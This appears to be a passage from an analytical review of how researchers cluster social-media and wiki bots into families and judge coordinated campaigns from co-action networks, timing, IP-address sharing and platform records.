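The connected-app cluster is a good example of a type of behaviour without a shared operator. Varol and colleagues suspect that some of its accounts belong to people who stopped using Twitter but left an app posting for them. The app may be the template these accounts share. Varol and colleagues also warn that accounts with similar strategies may target different groups and operate separately.

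Davis came closer to testing whether unrelated bots converge by pooling bots that other researchers had collected separately. The largest collection held about 20,600 accounts that had followed decoy accounts in 2009 and 2010. Another 2,029 had followed decoys that tweeted in Arabic between 2011 and 2013. Davis added traditional spambots and purchased fake followers from the Cresci collection. The features were the topics of each account's tweets and its use of retweets, mentions, hashtags and links.

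When Davis divided the accounts into three clusters, those in the first put links in about 90% of their tweets, those in the second mentioned other users in almost 70%, and those in the third used little except links. Each cluster contained bots from several collections. Accounts that different researchers found in different years and languages are unlikely to share an operator, so this is fair evidence of convergence. But the test is easy to pass, because features as broad as the share of tweets that contain a link would be expected to group unrelated bots together.

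The evidence for the clusters' names is weaker. Davis called them simple bots, sophisticated bots and fake followers, following an existing typology. The name "fake followers" has some support, since 86% of the purchased fake followers landed in that cluster. But accounts from the 2009–2010 decoys made up the largest part of every cluster, and nobody had established whether the ones in this cluster sold follows. An abandoned spambot might leave the same sparse record, so even if all fake followers behave alike, an account that behaves like one may have had another purpose.

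Davis also compared the clusters by suspensions, which the clustering had not used. By October 2019, Twitter had suspended more than 40% of the accounts in the fake-follower cluster, and the smallest share in the sophisticated cluster. A type is more useful if it predicts something beyond the features that define it. However, part of the difference may come from which collections the accounts belonged to. Twitter had suspended only 57 of the 2,029 accounts that followed the Arabic decoys, and 61% of that collection was in the sophisticated cluster.

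### A seven-letter code for each post

Alzahrani and colleagues built a more detailed taxonomy of one trade, promotion on Twitter. They gathered 2.8 million tweets from 2,615 accounts that earlier research had labelled as bots, and turned each tweet into a block of seven letters:

| Position | Property | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action | T tweet, R retweet, Y reply |
| 2 | Link | U present, X absent |
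| 3 | Media | I image, V video, M none |
| 4 | Emoji | J present, K absent |
| 5 | Hashtag | H present, Z absent |
| 6 | Text | D duplicate, Q unique, E empty |
| 7 | Sentiment | P positive, N negative, L neutral |

TXMKZDL is an original tweet with duplicated text, a neutral tone, and no link, media, emoji or hashtag. TUMKZDL is the same except that it has a link. The code allows 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 648 different blocks.

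The researchers count how often each block occurs in an account's history, so the account becomes a vector of counts. They compare these vectors by cosine distance. Suppose one bot has posted 80 tweets of the form TUMKZDL and 20 of the form TXMKZDL, and another has posted 30 and 70. Their similarity is:

(80 × 30 + 20 × 70) / (√6,800 × √5,800) = 0.605

The distance is 0.395. Average linkage then merges the accounts into a tree.

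Counting whole blocks preserves combinations of features that separate totals would lose. For example, one bot might post 50 duplicated tweets with links and 50 unique tweets without them, while another posts 50 duplicated tweets without links and 50 unique tweets with them. Half of each bot's tweets contain links and half are duplicates, so a method based on those two shares, like the ones Davis used for links and hashtags, would treat the bots as identical. Counting blocks puts them at the maximum distance, 1, because they have no blocks in common.

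The disadvantage is that blocks count as either identical or completely different. A bot that posts only TUMKZDL is at distance 1 from a bot that posts only TUMKZDP, although six of the seven letters match and the tweets differ only in tone. A bot that posts only YXVJHQN (negative replies with a video, an emoji and a hashtag) is also at distance 1 from the first bot. An operator could in principle move a bot a long way by changing "New shoes in stock" to "Lovely new shoes in stock". This matters less for bots that mix many kinds of post, because they usually have other blocks in common.

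### What the counts leave out

The vectors don't record the order of posts. Alzahrani and colleagues sort each account's blocks by date and later use the sequence to study change, but the clustering uses only totals. A bot that posted 500 tweets without links and then 500 with links has the same vector as one that alternated between the two. Digital DNA, which depends on unbroken runs, would easily distinguish them.

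The encoding also ignores the time between posts. It uses timestamps only to put posts in order, so 1,000 tweets in a week and 1,000 tweets over five years can produce identical counts. The letter D marks a duplicate text and U marks a tweet with a link, but the encoding doesn't record what the text says or where the link leads.

Like any comparison of overall habits, the method can therefore group unrelated accounts together and separate accounts that promote the same page within the same minute. This is acceptable if the aim is to describe how accounts promote things. But a family built from these counts isn't good evidence that its members work together, because the researchers had removed most of the information that could show this before clustering.

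### Four ways to promote something

Alzahrani and colleagues cut the tree into four families, partly because four gave finer distinctions than two. The reported family sizes add up to 388 accounts, but the dataset has 2,615.

| Family | Accounts | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Tweeters | 129 | New, neutral text in original tweets, with few links, media, hashtags or emojis |
| Duplicators with URLs | 101 | Links with repeated text, in a neutral or positive tone |
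| Content Multipliers | 64 | Many retweets and replies, heavy use of media, hashtags, emojis and links, and the largest share of negative posts |
| Informed Contributors | 94 | Links with new or repeated text, regular media, hashtags and emojis, and a mostly positive tone |

These descriptions can help in designing filters. A filter that looks for repeated text with links should catch many Duplicators with URLs but miss most Unique Tweeters. A filter that looks for unusually heavy use of hashtags and emojis would work better on Content Multipliers. But the descriptions go out of date as bots change. In *Bots Don't Sit Still*, Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025) found that the features of the same 2,615 bots drifted over the years.

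The families overlap more than their names suggest. Alzahrani and colleagues list eight blocks that are common in all four:

- with a link: TUMKZDL, TUMKZDP, TUMKZEL, TUMKZQL and TUMKZQP
- without a link: TXMKZDL, TXMKZDP and TXMKZQL

All eight are original tweets with no media, emoji or hashtag. They differ only in whether they have a link, whether the text is new, repeated or empty, and whether the tone is neutral or positive. (The paper's explanations of TUMKZDP and TXMKZDP mention a hashtag, but Z means there is none.) Even the Content Multipliers, which use videos and emojis, post many plain tweets.

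Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that detection systems could use these common blocks as signatures of promotional bots, but that seems unlikely to work for all of them. TXMKZQL, for example, is a plain tweet with new text in a neutral tone, which must be one of the most ordinary things people post. The study included no human accounts, so it couldn't show that any block is more typical of bots than of people.

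Some blocks occur in only one family. Content Multipliers have the most of these, mainly replies and retweets with media, emojis, repeated text or a negative tone. Informed Contributors have some too, which are replies without media that express a clear sentiment. Duplicators with URLs have none, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Unique Tweeters have any. The Duplicators differ from the other families only in how often they use blocks that other bots also use. Because these proportions vary continuously, an account could leave the family by posting a few hundred tweets of another kind.

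The names also need some care. "Duplicators with URLs" describes what the accounts do, but "Informed Contributors" suggests that the accounts know something, and none of the seven letters measures accuracy or knowledge. It would be safer to describe them as accounts that use links and decoration with a cheerful tone.

### The trades of Reddit

Sun and colleagues cover a much wider range of jobs. They took their bots from two public ranking projects that collect the "good bot" and "bad bot" replies Reddit users leave under automated posts, and kept accounts with at least ten votes. Most of these bots are open about being automated. Reddit long gave programmers fairly free access to its data, and its users wrote an etiquette guide for bots called the Bottiquette, so many people built bots as a hobby or to help a community.

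Sun and colleagues used 23 features, ten of which describe something other than topic. These ten include how evenly a bot spreads its posts over the hours of the day, how much its response time varies, how often users summon it by name or with a command, and how large and varied its vocabulary is.

Some of the 18 types are centred on a subject, such as gaming, politics, or technology and programming. Others are distinguished by how their bots behave, such as waiting for a command or concentrating on a single community. The bots in four of the types do governance, moderation or utility work.

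Each type has 188 bots on average. Sun and colleagues describe the bots as independently developed, so it is very unlikely that each type has a single operator. But they don't list the bots' owners, so nobody can count each type's operators from their data.

Members of a type don't always do the same job either. The Entertainment type includes Roboragi, which supplied information about anime, and quzingler_bot, which generated dialogue inspired by Shakespeare. The Relationship type includes both rlcd-bot, an identity-verification service, and VisualMod, an AI-powered community character. A moderator deciding which bots to allow would be unlikely to treat those two the same way. We should expect such pairings when most of the features used to group the bots are topics.

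Sun and colleagues also used the types to track the bot population over time. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its programming interface. Most types had appeared by 2016, and none had disappeared by 2026. Each type's share of the active bots changed little, even as the total shrank. Sun and colleagues interpret this stability as the persistence of ecological roles, meaning that Reddit still has the same kinds of work for bots.

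That may be right, but stable shares are weak evidence for it. Sorting the same bots by the first letter of their names would also give steady shares if bots stopped working at about the same rate whatever their initial, even though initials are not ecological roles. Sun and colleagues also gave each bot one type based on its whole history, so a bot that changed its habits halfway through would not change the mix.

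Types are more informative when they change differently over time, and on Reddit they differed more in how their activity changed than in how their numbers of accounts did. Conversational bots posted far more in late 2020 and early 2021, when developers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate particular communities. Community Governance bots commented more in 2019, but Platform Governance bots and Reddit's own AutoModerator have since largely replaced them. An arbitrary grouping, such as by the accounts' initials, would not have revealed either change.

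### When dozens of bots fell silent together

Wikipedia offers a clearer example of types of bot that fared differently. It is an encyclopedia rather than a social network, but researchers can learn a bot's job there without inferring it from behaviour, because anyone who wants to run a bot has to describe its functions and get approval from a group of experienced developers.

In *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia*, Zheng, Albano and colleagues (2019) read the descriptions of 200 bots and listed 25 functions, such as fixing links and identifying vandals. They linked functions that the same bots tended to perform, then used an algorithm to find densely connected groups and made some manual adjustments to arrive at nine roles. Fixers, for example, correct links and typing errors, while Protectors deal with vandalism and spam. They then trained a classifier to assign roles to all 1,601 registered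 bots.

This made it possible to test how well a bot's behaviour predicts its role. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.70, pooled over all roles, when it used only the distribution of a bot's edits among seven areas of the site, such as articles and user pages. Adding verbs from the operators' descriptions raised the score to 0.91. Where a bot edits is a reasonable clue to its role, but a written description helps a lot. More detailed records of the edits might have narrowed the gap between the two scores.

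Volunteers develop and run Wikipedia's bots, and several bots often do the same work. Eighteen anti-vandalism bots were active in 2008, but only eight remained after ClueBot NG, a more capable one, arrived in 2011. One operator can also cover several roles, even with a single account. AnomieBOT has 69 listed tasks and counts as a Fixer, a Tagger (a bot that labels articles) and a Clerk (a bot that updates records and statistics).

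The most striking case is the Connectors, bots that link Wikipedia to other sites and link its language editions to one another. Dozens of them maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. In 2013, the Wikipedia community agreed to move those links to Wikidata, a shared database, which left the bots with little to do. Over the following year, the number of active Connectors fell by 54% and their edits fell by 90%.

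Accounts that change their behaviour at the same time needn't have a common operator. In this case, dozens of volunteers' bots made the same kind of edit for years, then stopped together because a public decision had made their work unnecessary. A change in a platform's rules can produce the same pattern among social media bots, though an analyst who saw it on a commercial platform might well conclude that somebody had shut down a botnet.

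These examples show that unrelated bots can share a type, but they don't show how often this happens among covert bots. The Wikipedia bots are registered, and Sun and colleagues say that their data do not cover covert bots or coordinated botnets. In the market for spam or political manipulation, a few large operators might own most of the accounts in a family. Clustering accounts by posting habits could produce the same family whether its accounts belonged to a few operators or to many unrelated ones.

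### One bot, several correct families

Since a family's meaning depends on the recorded features, the same bot can belong to very different families without anyone making a mistake. Take a newspaper's bot that posts a new headline and a link every three hours. If each of the four social media studies had included it, the likely results would have been:

| Study | Main features | Probable companions | What they have in common |
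|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Form and tone of each post | Advertisers who write new text for each link | A way of composing posts |
| Sun and colleagues | Topics, timing, communities and language | Other bots that cover the same news, such as politics or sport | Mainly a subject |
| Varol and colleagues | Profiles, contacts, timing and language | Accounts that post through connected apps | An automated way of using Twitter |
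| Davis | Topics and use of links, mentions, hashtags and retweets | Link spammers | Links in nearly every post |

The groupings serve different purposes. A platform that wants to limit repetitive posting needs something like the blocks, while a researcher who wants to know which bots cover elections needs to group them by topic. Neither grouping shows who owns the newspaper's bot.

The choice of features can also determine whether a campaign shows up as a cluster. Davis originally included the Cresci collection's three groups of social spambots: the Rome retweeters, the promoters of the Talnts app and the Amazon advertisers. With seven clusters, each group had a cluster almost to itself, while the other four clusters mixed bots from different collections. Nearly all the accounts within each group shared the same main topic, and Davis removed all three groups from the main experiments as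 biased data. That was reasonable for a general typology, because "promotes Talnts" is not a type of bot, but those three clusters would have been the most interesting result in the thesis for someone investigating campaigns.

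## The case that a campaign needs evidence of joint action or control

Unrelated bots can behave alike, and one operator's accounts can fall into several families. On a third view, a family is therefore only a list of accounts that deserve a closer look. Calling them a campaign requires evidence that they acted together or records of who controls them.

Researchers can find evidence of joint action in public posts, if they can get access to them. Evidence of control is harder to obtain because it is mostly in login and device records, which platforms rarely share.

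### Automation and coordination

Bot detectors estimate whether software runs an account. Whether accounts coordinate is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Acting alone | Acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | A newspaper's headline bot | The Rome accounts that retweeted a candidate within minutes |
| Run by hand | An ordinary user | The investors who organised on Reddit to buy GameStop shares |

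A bot score therefore can't establish whether a campaign exists. Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, noted that computer scientists had paid too little attention to orchestrated activity by accounts, whatever their degree of automation. They also cite earlier work that divides influence campaigns into three kinds: those run by a central team, those that infiltrate an existing movement, and those that emerge from shared beliefs without anyone giving orders. An investigator who looks for one operator behind every campaign will misread the third kind.

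*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination as several actors working together in pursuit of an intent. The definition doesn't require software or deception, so it covers boycotts and protests as well as disinformation. It is hard to apply because posts don't record intent. Researchers can only measure how often accounts do the same thing and judge whether that is too often to be a coincidence.

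### From shared items to groups

Researchers usually measure joint action with co-action networks. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) built one from about 4.5 million tweets, nearly all posted between 7 October and 15 December 2023, using a general framework that Pacheco and colleagues published in 2021.

The first step is to draw a graph with accounts on one side and items on the other. A line joins each account to every item it used, weighted by how many times the account used that item. Elmas and colleagues used five kinds of item: retweeted accounts, hashtags, links, words and images. They dropped items that fewer than five accounts had used, and accounts that had used fewer than five different items.

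The second step gives rare items more weight than popular ones. The standard formula, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), comes from text search. In its common form, the weight of item i for account u is:

w(u, i) = (number of times u used i) × log(N / nᵢ)

N is the number of accounts in the dataset, and nᵢ is the number that used the item. An item that every account used gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0.

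Suppose there are 1,000 accounts. Half of them retweeted a film star, but only ten retweeted an obscure activist called Ana, and another ten retweeted an equally obscure one called Ben. Three of the accounts have these counts:

| Account | Retweets of the film star | Retweets of Ana | Retweets of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The third step is to compare accounts by cosine similarity. On the raw counts, F is much more similar to G (0.96) than to H (0.61), because F and G both retweet the film star constantly. With base-10 logarithms, TF-IDF multiplies the film star's column by 0.30 and the activists' columns by 2. The similarity between F and G then falls to 0.36, and the similarity between F and H rises to 0.84. F and H now stand out as the pair to examine, as an investigator would want.

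To set a threshold, Elmas and colleagues ranked the similarities and kept the top 0.001%. Their 49,333 accounts form about 1.2 billion pairs, so this could leave some 12,000 links. The threshold is strict but relative, so it would keep the most similar pairs even in a dataset where nobody had coordinated.

Finally, the researchers merged the five networks, joining two accounts if at least one kind of item still linked them, and kept the connected components with at least six accounts. Other studies look for densely linked communities within a component. This helps stop one stray account from joining two separate groups, as it can under single linkage.

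None of these steps uses timing. If F retweeted Ana in October and H did so in December, they match as well as if they had acted in the same minute. They needn't have retweeted the same post either, because the item is the account they retweeted. A link may therefore show only a shared interest.

### Adding a time window

Weber and Neumann divided the stream of posts into time windows of 15 minutes, an hour, six hours or a day, and linked two accounts whenever both retweeted the same tweet within one window. They weighted each link by the number of times this happened. They chose these window lengths partly because earlier research had found that 75% of retweets come within six hours of the original post. Accounts that want to make a tweet look popular have to act faster than that to stand out.

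Fixed windows can separate retweets that are close together in time. Retweets at 10:14 and 10:16 fall in different 15-minute windows, even though retweets at 10:00 and 10:14 share one. SynchroTrap avoids this by comparing the times of two actions directly.

Weber and Neumann found groups by splitting the network into communities and starting from the heaviest link in each. They kept adding the next heaviest connected link, stopping before the group's average link weight fell too sharply or dropped below the network's average. This left small groups whose members repeatedly retweeted the same things.

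They tried the method on tweets about an Australian regional election in March 2018 and on tweets that the Internet Research Agency's accounts posted in 2016. With 15-minute windows, the results were:

| | Election discussion | Internet Research Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the dataset | 20,563 | 1,381 |
| Accounts with at least one link | 8,855 (43%) | 855 (62%) |
| Accounts in a tightly linked group | 633 (3%) | 113 (8%) |

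Among people discussing an election, 43% retweeted the same tweet as somebody else in the same 15-minute window. A single match like this is therefore almost no evidence of coordination. The agency's figure is higher, but its accounts retweeted far more often and had a year to produce a match, compared with 18 days for the election.

The last row counts against using joint action as a test of common control. All 1,381 accounts in the second column belonged to one organisation, yet only 8% were in a tightly linked group. An investigator who required evidence of joint retweeting would have missed most of the operator's accounts, though searches for other co-actions, such as mentioning the same people, would have caught some of them.

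### Eleven groups in a war

Elmas and colleagues ended up with 11 components containing 542 accounts, about 1% of the 49,333. In most components, the accounts retweeted the same few sources. The largest promoted two accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Others promoted an anonymous Indonesian news aggregator, the press office of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and an Indian fact-checking organisation. In three components, the accounts had pasted identical text.

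The pasted text is much better evidence of joint action than the retweets, because strangers often like the same sources but don't independently write the same two sentences. However, one of the texts asked American lawmakers to press for de-escalation in Gaza and linked to a ceasefire petition by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that had promoted the petition openly. Supporters of such petitions often paste a suggested message, so the shared wording may have an innocent explanation.

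But apart from one tweet in Chinese, these accounts had posted nothing of their own, and they retweeted heavily. Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of retweet bots may have joined in, but say this needs confirmation. So the lobbying campaign was real and the accounts acted together, but nobody has shown whether software ran them or who controlled them.

Elmas and colleagues say that the accounts in the Khamenei component seem mainly to amplify Iran's political elite, but that more evidence would be needed to show state sponsorship. Khamenei's admirers could also have retweeted the same two accounts without being told to.

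Joint action does not imply deception either. Most of the 11 groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The researchers examined 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted, and identified 12 as misleading. All 12 circulated in three groups. A group that retweeted Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation, used the most toxic language, but none of the 12 posts came from it.

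The true number of misleading posts may be higher, because one of the researchers checked only the 12 posts that a language model, GPT 5.2, had flagged among the 191. The count also leaves out a group that pasted a contested claim about a hospital explosion in Gaza, because its members hadn't retweeted the claim often enough to qualify. Still, a platform that removed all 11 groups for coordinating would have silenced many people who were asking for a ceasefire or for internet access in Gaza.

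### When genuine groups act together

The main objection to relying on co-action networks is that fans, activists and party branches also act together, often more openly and enthusiastically than covert operations do.

For *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) collected 24,463 TikTok videos that carried German parties' hashtags in the two weeks before the June 2024 European Parliament election. They linked accounts that shared a sequence of hashtags, a video description, a web address, a sound, speech or pictures, and kept each kind of link in its own layer of the network.

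Some of the clusters look suspicious. In one, all the usernames started with the same word, and in another most combined a woman's first name with a string of numbers. The accounts posted clips from news and talk shows with slanted captions, and most stopped posting after the election. In some cases, the same person appeared in videos on several accounts, which comes close to public evidence of common control.

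Other clusters had more ordinary explanations:

- Critics of a party used its hashtags to attack it, which put them in the same cluster as its supporters.
- The comparison of pictures linked videos that had nothing in common except long stretches of black screen.
- Many accounts that supported a right-wing party used the song "L'amour Toujours", which had caused a national scandal in May after people in a bar shouted racist slogans to it. The accounts stayed active after the election and showed no clear signs of automation.
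- Official accounts of Volt, a small pro-European party, shared their party's campaign material.

Classifying the black screens and the critics as campaigns is plainly wrong, because the accounts had no common purpose. The song's users did have one, but they may never have planned anything together. Wohlert and colleagues suggest that the song created a bond between them. Volt's accounts were coordinating, but not covertly.

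TikTok's design makes such matches more common because the app suggests popular sounds to people posting videos. About half of the accounts in the dataset shared a sound with another account at least once. A covert campaign could hide among these accounts by using the same songs.

### Raising the standard of proof

Researchers can respond to this objection by requiring stronger matches. Wohlert and colleagues compared keeping a link only if two accounts had matched several times with keeping it only if they had matched within one, two or five minutes. Requiring repeated matches gave clearer clusters. For hashtag sequences and video descriptions, they settled on at least ten matches.

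A short time window is a poor test of coordination for popular items because coincidences are frequent. If people post 5,000 videos with one song, spread evenly over two weeks, any given video has about a 39% chance of another appearing within a minute of it. Ten matches between the same two accounts are much harder to explain by chance. But devoted supporters might use their party's hashtags in every video, so they could match repeatedly without coordinating. Wohlert and colleagues also chose their filters by how coherent the clusters looked, without knowing which accounts had coordinated.

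Another reply is to require several kinds of trace, such as shared links as well as shared retweets. The strictest rule counts accounts as coordinated only if they match in every kind of action. According to Mannocci and colleagues, this rule isolates the most tightly aligned accounts but may leave very few.

In the data on the Israel-Hamas war, no pair of accounts passed the threshold on more than one kind of item, so a rule requiring two would have eliminated all 11 groups, including those that pasted identical text. Elmas and colleagues suggest that campaigns divide their methods among separate sets of accounts, presumably to evade detection. If so, requiring several traces would favour the more careful operators.

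The traces also have to be independent. In the TikTok study, many accounts matched on both hashtags and descriptions, but TikTok's descriptions contain the hashtags. A match on the whole description guarantees a match on the hashtags, so the hashtag match adds no evidence.

A third reply is to compare suspected groups with ordinary ones. Weber and Neumann sorted other accounts from the election discussion into random groups of the same sizes as the detected ones. Members of the detected groups wrote similar text, while members of the random groups mostly didn't. This suggests that the detected groups weren't just the product of chance, although accounts that retweet the same posts are bound to repeat some of the same words.

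Comparison with random groups is a weak test, however, because members of a fan club would also resemble one another more than randomly chosen people do. Weber and Neumann also had a stricter comparison group, 134 accounts that belonged to parties and candidates. Nine of these accounts formed three tightly linked groups by retweeting the same tweets within 15 minutes. If a suspected network acts no faster and no more repetitively than a party's own accounts, its joint action gives little reason to think it is covert, and an investigator would need evidence of who controls it.

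### Grouping accounts by their addresses

*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) looked for control directly and ignored what accounts posted. Like SynchroTrap, it started from the premise that an operator has a limited number of machines. Stringhini and colleagues reasoned that a criminal will connect several infected computers to each account, so that losing one doesn't put the account out of action. Accounts under common control should therefore share many IP addresses.

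The number of IP addresses an account is used from is a poor clue by itself, since most people use their accounts at home, at work and on a phone. In one day's records from a large webmail service, 32% of the accounts accessed from ten or more addresses sent no spam. EvilCohort therefore checks whether accounts share addresses.

Suppose one account connects from IP addresses 1 to 12 and another from addresses 3 to 14, so that they share ten. A business traveller may also use 12 addresses in a day, but is unlikely to share ten of them with any one stranger. EvilCohort discards accounts with too few addresses, links the rest by how many addresses they share, and uses a community-detection algorithm to find densely linked groups. Unlike SynchroTrap, it doesn't need the accounts to act at the same time. It also doesn't need them to post anything, so a platform could in principle find them from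 their logins before they sent their first message.

The threshold has a large effect. On the day's webmail records, Stringhini and colleagues obtained these results:

| Address threshold | Accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts in apparently innocent groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0% |

With a threshold of ten, EvilCohort flagged about 1.2 million webmail accounts over five months. The service's own filters had caught spam from 59% of them on the day of detection.

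The error rates are less impressive than they look because Stringhini and colleagues counted a whole group as malicious if at least 10% of its members were known heavy spammers, so a group that was 90% innocent could have been counted. They also inspected 100 groups by hand and found signs of automation in every one. Like the precision figures for SynchroTrap, these results support the claim that the accounts were malicious but don't show that each group had a single operator.

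The team also tested EvilCohort on eight days of logins to four social networks. It found 83 groups containing 111,647 accounts, and 79 of the groups were on the largest network. The researchers had no ground truth for these accounts, so they compared their activity with that of ordinary users. Ordinary logins follow a day-night cycle, but logins in most of the groups came in regular bursts or continued around the clock.

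One group of 5,727 accounts showed both patterns. Stringhini and colleagues think these were real people's accounts that criminals had hijacked, and that the owners and hijackers were using them at the same time. EvilCohort's grouping can't distinguish fake accounts from hijacked ones. A platform can delete a fake account, but it has to return a hijacked one to its owner, who controls it only part of the time and has nothing to do with the campaign.

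Shared addresses can also mislead. People who use Tor, an anonymity service, may look like a group because they reach websites through a common set of computers. Customers of an internet provider that keeps reassigning its addresses may look like a group too. If the owner of some infected computers rents them to two spammers, both spammers' accounts may be grouped together. An operator who knows about the method can give each account its own address, but then loses the use of an account whenever the machine at that address goes offline.

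### What platforms can see

Besides addresses, platforms have data on login patterns, devices and connections among accounts, which DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists as evidence that outside researchers lack.

But evidence about a device doesn't show whether a government was involved. According to DiResta, technical records might give a platform confidence that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it, or what it was meant to achieve. Governments, armed forces, political parties, public relations firms and mercenaries have all run influence operations. A firm's staff may use the same office and phones whether they are working for a ministry, a political party or a shop, so an investigator needs other evidence to identify the client, such as a contract, a payment or a witness.

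Other companies sometimes have part of the missing evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who generated comments and images that a set of likely inauthentic accounts posted on X. OpenAI could see who had generated the material and X could see which accounts posted it, but neither company's records would have shown both.

Outside researchers can also contribute evidence because they can follow an operation across several platforms, while each platform mainly sees activity on its own service. DiResta recalls that this evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't.

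### What outsiders can still check

Such checks depend on access to the removed accounts. Platforms used to release datasets of these accounts' posts to researchers, and sometimes to the public. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked on these analyses, published more than 70 reports on takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. DiResta is therefore defending a former employer's work, but the datasets did make it possible to test platforms' claims.

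In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Within a week, the Stanford group and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis that discussed the limits of those attributions. They found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. Without the posts, the public would have known that China and Iran were interfering in an election, but not how little response most of the tweets got.

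Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the data, and political pressure later led to the closure of the Stanford group. X still announces some discoveries, such as a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts in August 2026, but DiResta complains that X revealed little beyond the accounts' existence. The Strategist, a website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, similarly complains that X made another claim about spam accounts without identifying them or explaining how it had counted them. DiResta's *Transparency is Censorship* reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for not giving eligible researchers access to public data.

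The lack of data makes rumours harder to settle. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck the Russian technology company Yandex's data centres, politicians and commentators claimed that the attack had silenced Russian propaganda bots. A genuine chart showed a steep fall in automated internet traffic. But DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, argues that this doesn't show that propaganda accounts disappeared, and that much of the supposed confirmation came from people's impressions of social media. To test the claim, researchers would need to know which accounts stopped posting and who ran them.

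Some researchers now count total messages instead of studying individual accounts. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described this approach in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They studied 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Many of the stories contained a word that people had rarely used with Zelenskyy's name before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure a story's spread by counting the messages on X that contained both words. They also read a large sample of the messages to check that the counts reflected the story's spread.

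On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all messages about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Such counts can measure a campaign's reach even when data is limited, but they don't show which accounts acted together. The researchers could attribute the stories to Storm-1516 only because the campaign was already well documented.

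## Do the clusters exist in the data or come from the analyst's choices?

All three views of a family assume that its members form a real group. Hierarchical clustering can't establish this, because it returns a complete tree for any set of accounts, even one with no groups.

Suppose 100 accounts differ only in how often they post links. The first puts a link in 1% of its posts, the next in 2%, and so on up to 100%, with no gap along the way. An analyst who splits them in the middle still gets 50 "link avoiders" and 50 "link posters", with an average silhouette score of 0.62. That score looks respectable, even though the accounts at 50% and 51% are in different families despite behaving almost identically.

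Now suppose the analyst had collected only the 30 accounts with the fewest links and the 30 with the most. The score would rise to 0.85 without any account changing its behaviour, because the gap between the two families comes entirely from leaving out the accounts in between.

Dividing a continuous range can still be useful, as when doctors call a blood pressure high. But the boundary is a convention, and another analyst could reasonably put it elsewhere.

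### Features and weights

*Investigating the difference between trolls, social bots, and humans on Twitter*, by Mazza, Avvenuti and colleagues, shows how much the choice of features matters. They described 91,632 accounts by 99 features in three sets. "Credibility" covered profiles, followers and account age, "initiative" covered how much an account originated rather than reshared, and "adaptability" covered variation in an account's language and timing. When they plotted the accounts by credibility alone, humans, bots and state-backed trolls (accounts that people run for governments) mostly overlapped, but when they plotted the same accounts using all three sets, many groups of a single kind were well separated.

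The clusters also depend on which features researchers drop. Sun and colleagues dropped ten Reddit features that contributed little to the two main directions of variation, but a feature that distinguishes one small type of bot from the rest may contribute little to either. One of the ten was the share of a bot's posts that are unique. That feature is similar to the letter for duplicated text in the promotional-bot study, which helps to distinguish the Duplicators with URLs from the Unique Tweeters. Without it, the Reddit clustering could hardly have found that division.

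Weighting can change the result even when the features stay the same. Suppose two bots each post 900 plain tweets with a link. One also posts 100 replies with videos, and the other posts 100 angry retweets. On raw counts, the two are almost identical, with a cosine distance of 0.012. If every bot in the dataset posts plain tweets with links, TF-IDF gives those tweets a weight of zero, and the distance becomes 1. Either weighting is defensible, but raw counts emphasise what a bot posts most, while TF-IDF emphasises what distinguishes it from other bots. Alzahrani and colleagues used raw counts, so the plain tweets that are common in all four families probably influenced the grouping strongly.

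### Two families or four

The five accounts in the earlier example formed one, two or three families depending on the linkage and the height of the cut. Alzahrani and colleagues used several indices to compare possible cuts. Two clusters also looked reasonable on some indices, including the silhouette score, but the researchers preferred four because they gave finer distinctions.

The two choices don't contradict each other, since cutting the same tree lower only subdivides the larger groups. But the finer boundaries have less support, and at least one of the four families looks loose. Alzahrani and colleagues found that 13 of the 64 Content Multipliers used Christmas emojis, and these 13 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.16, compared with 0.46 for the five Unique Tweeters that used them. The 13 may not be typical of their family, but the Content Multipliers could partly be a collection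 of unusual bots that fit nowhere else.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested the families by checking whether their members change in the same ways. They recorded "mutations" in each bot's history, such as when a block first appears, changes in one of its letters, or disappears. They conclude that bots share more mutations within families than between them, but their figures don't show this.

Within a family, they compared bots in pairs, and the average overlap ranged from 0.29 to 0.38. Between families, they pooled each family's mutations and divided the number in common by the sum of the two totals. These are different measures, so comparing them means little. The second also can't exceed 0.5, even for two identical families:

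| Families compared | Mutations in each | In common | Reported ratio | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Tweeters, Informed Contributors | 221 and 236 | 205 | 0.449 | 0.81 |
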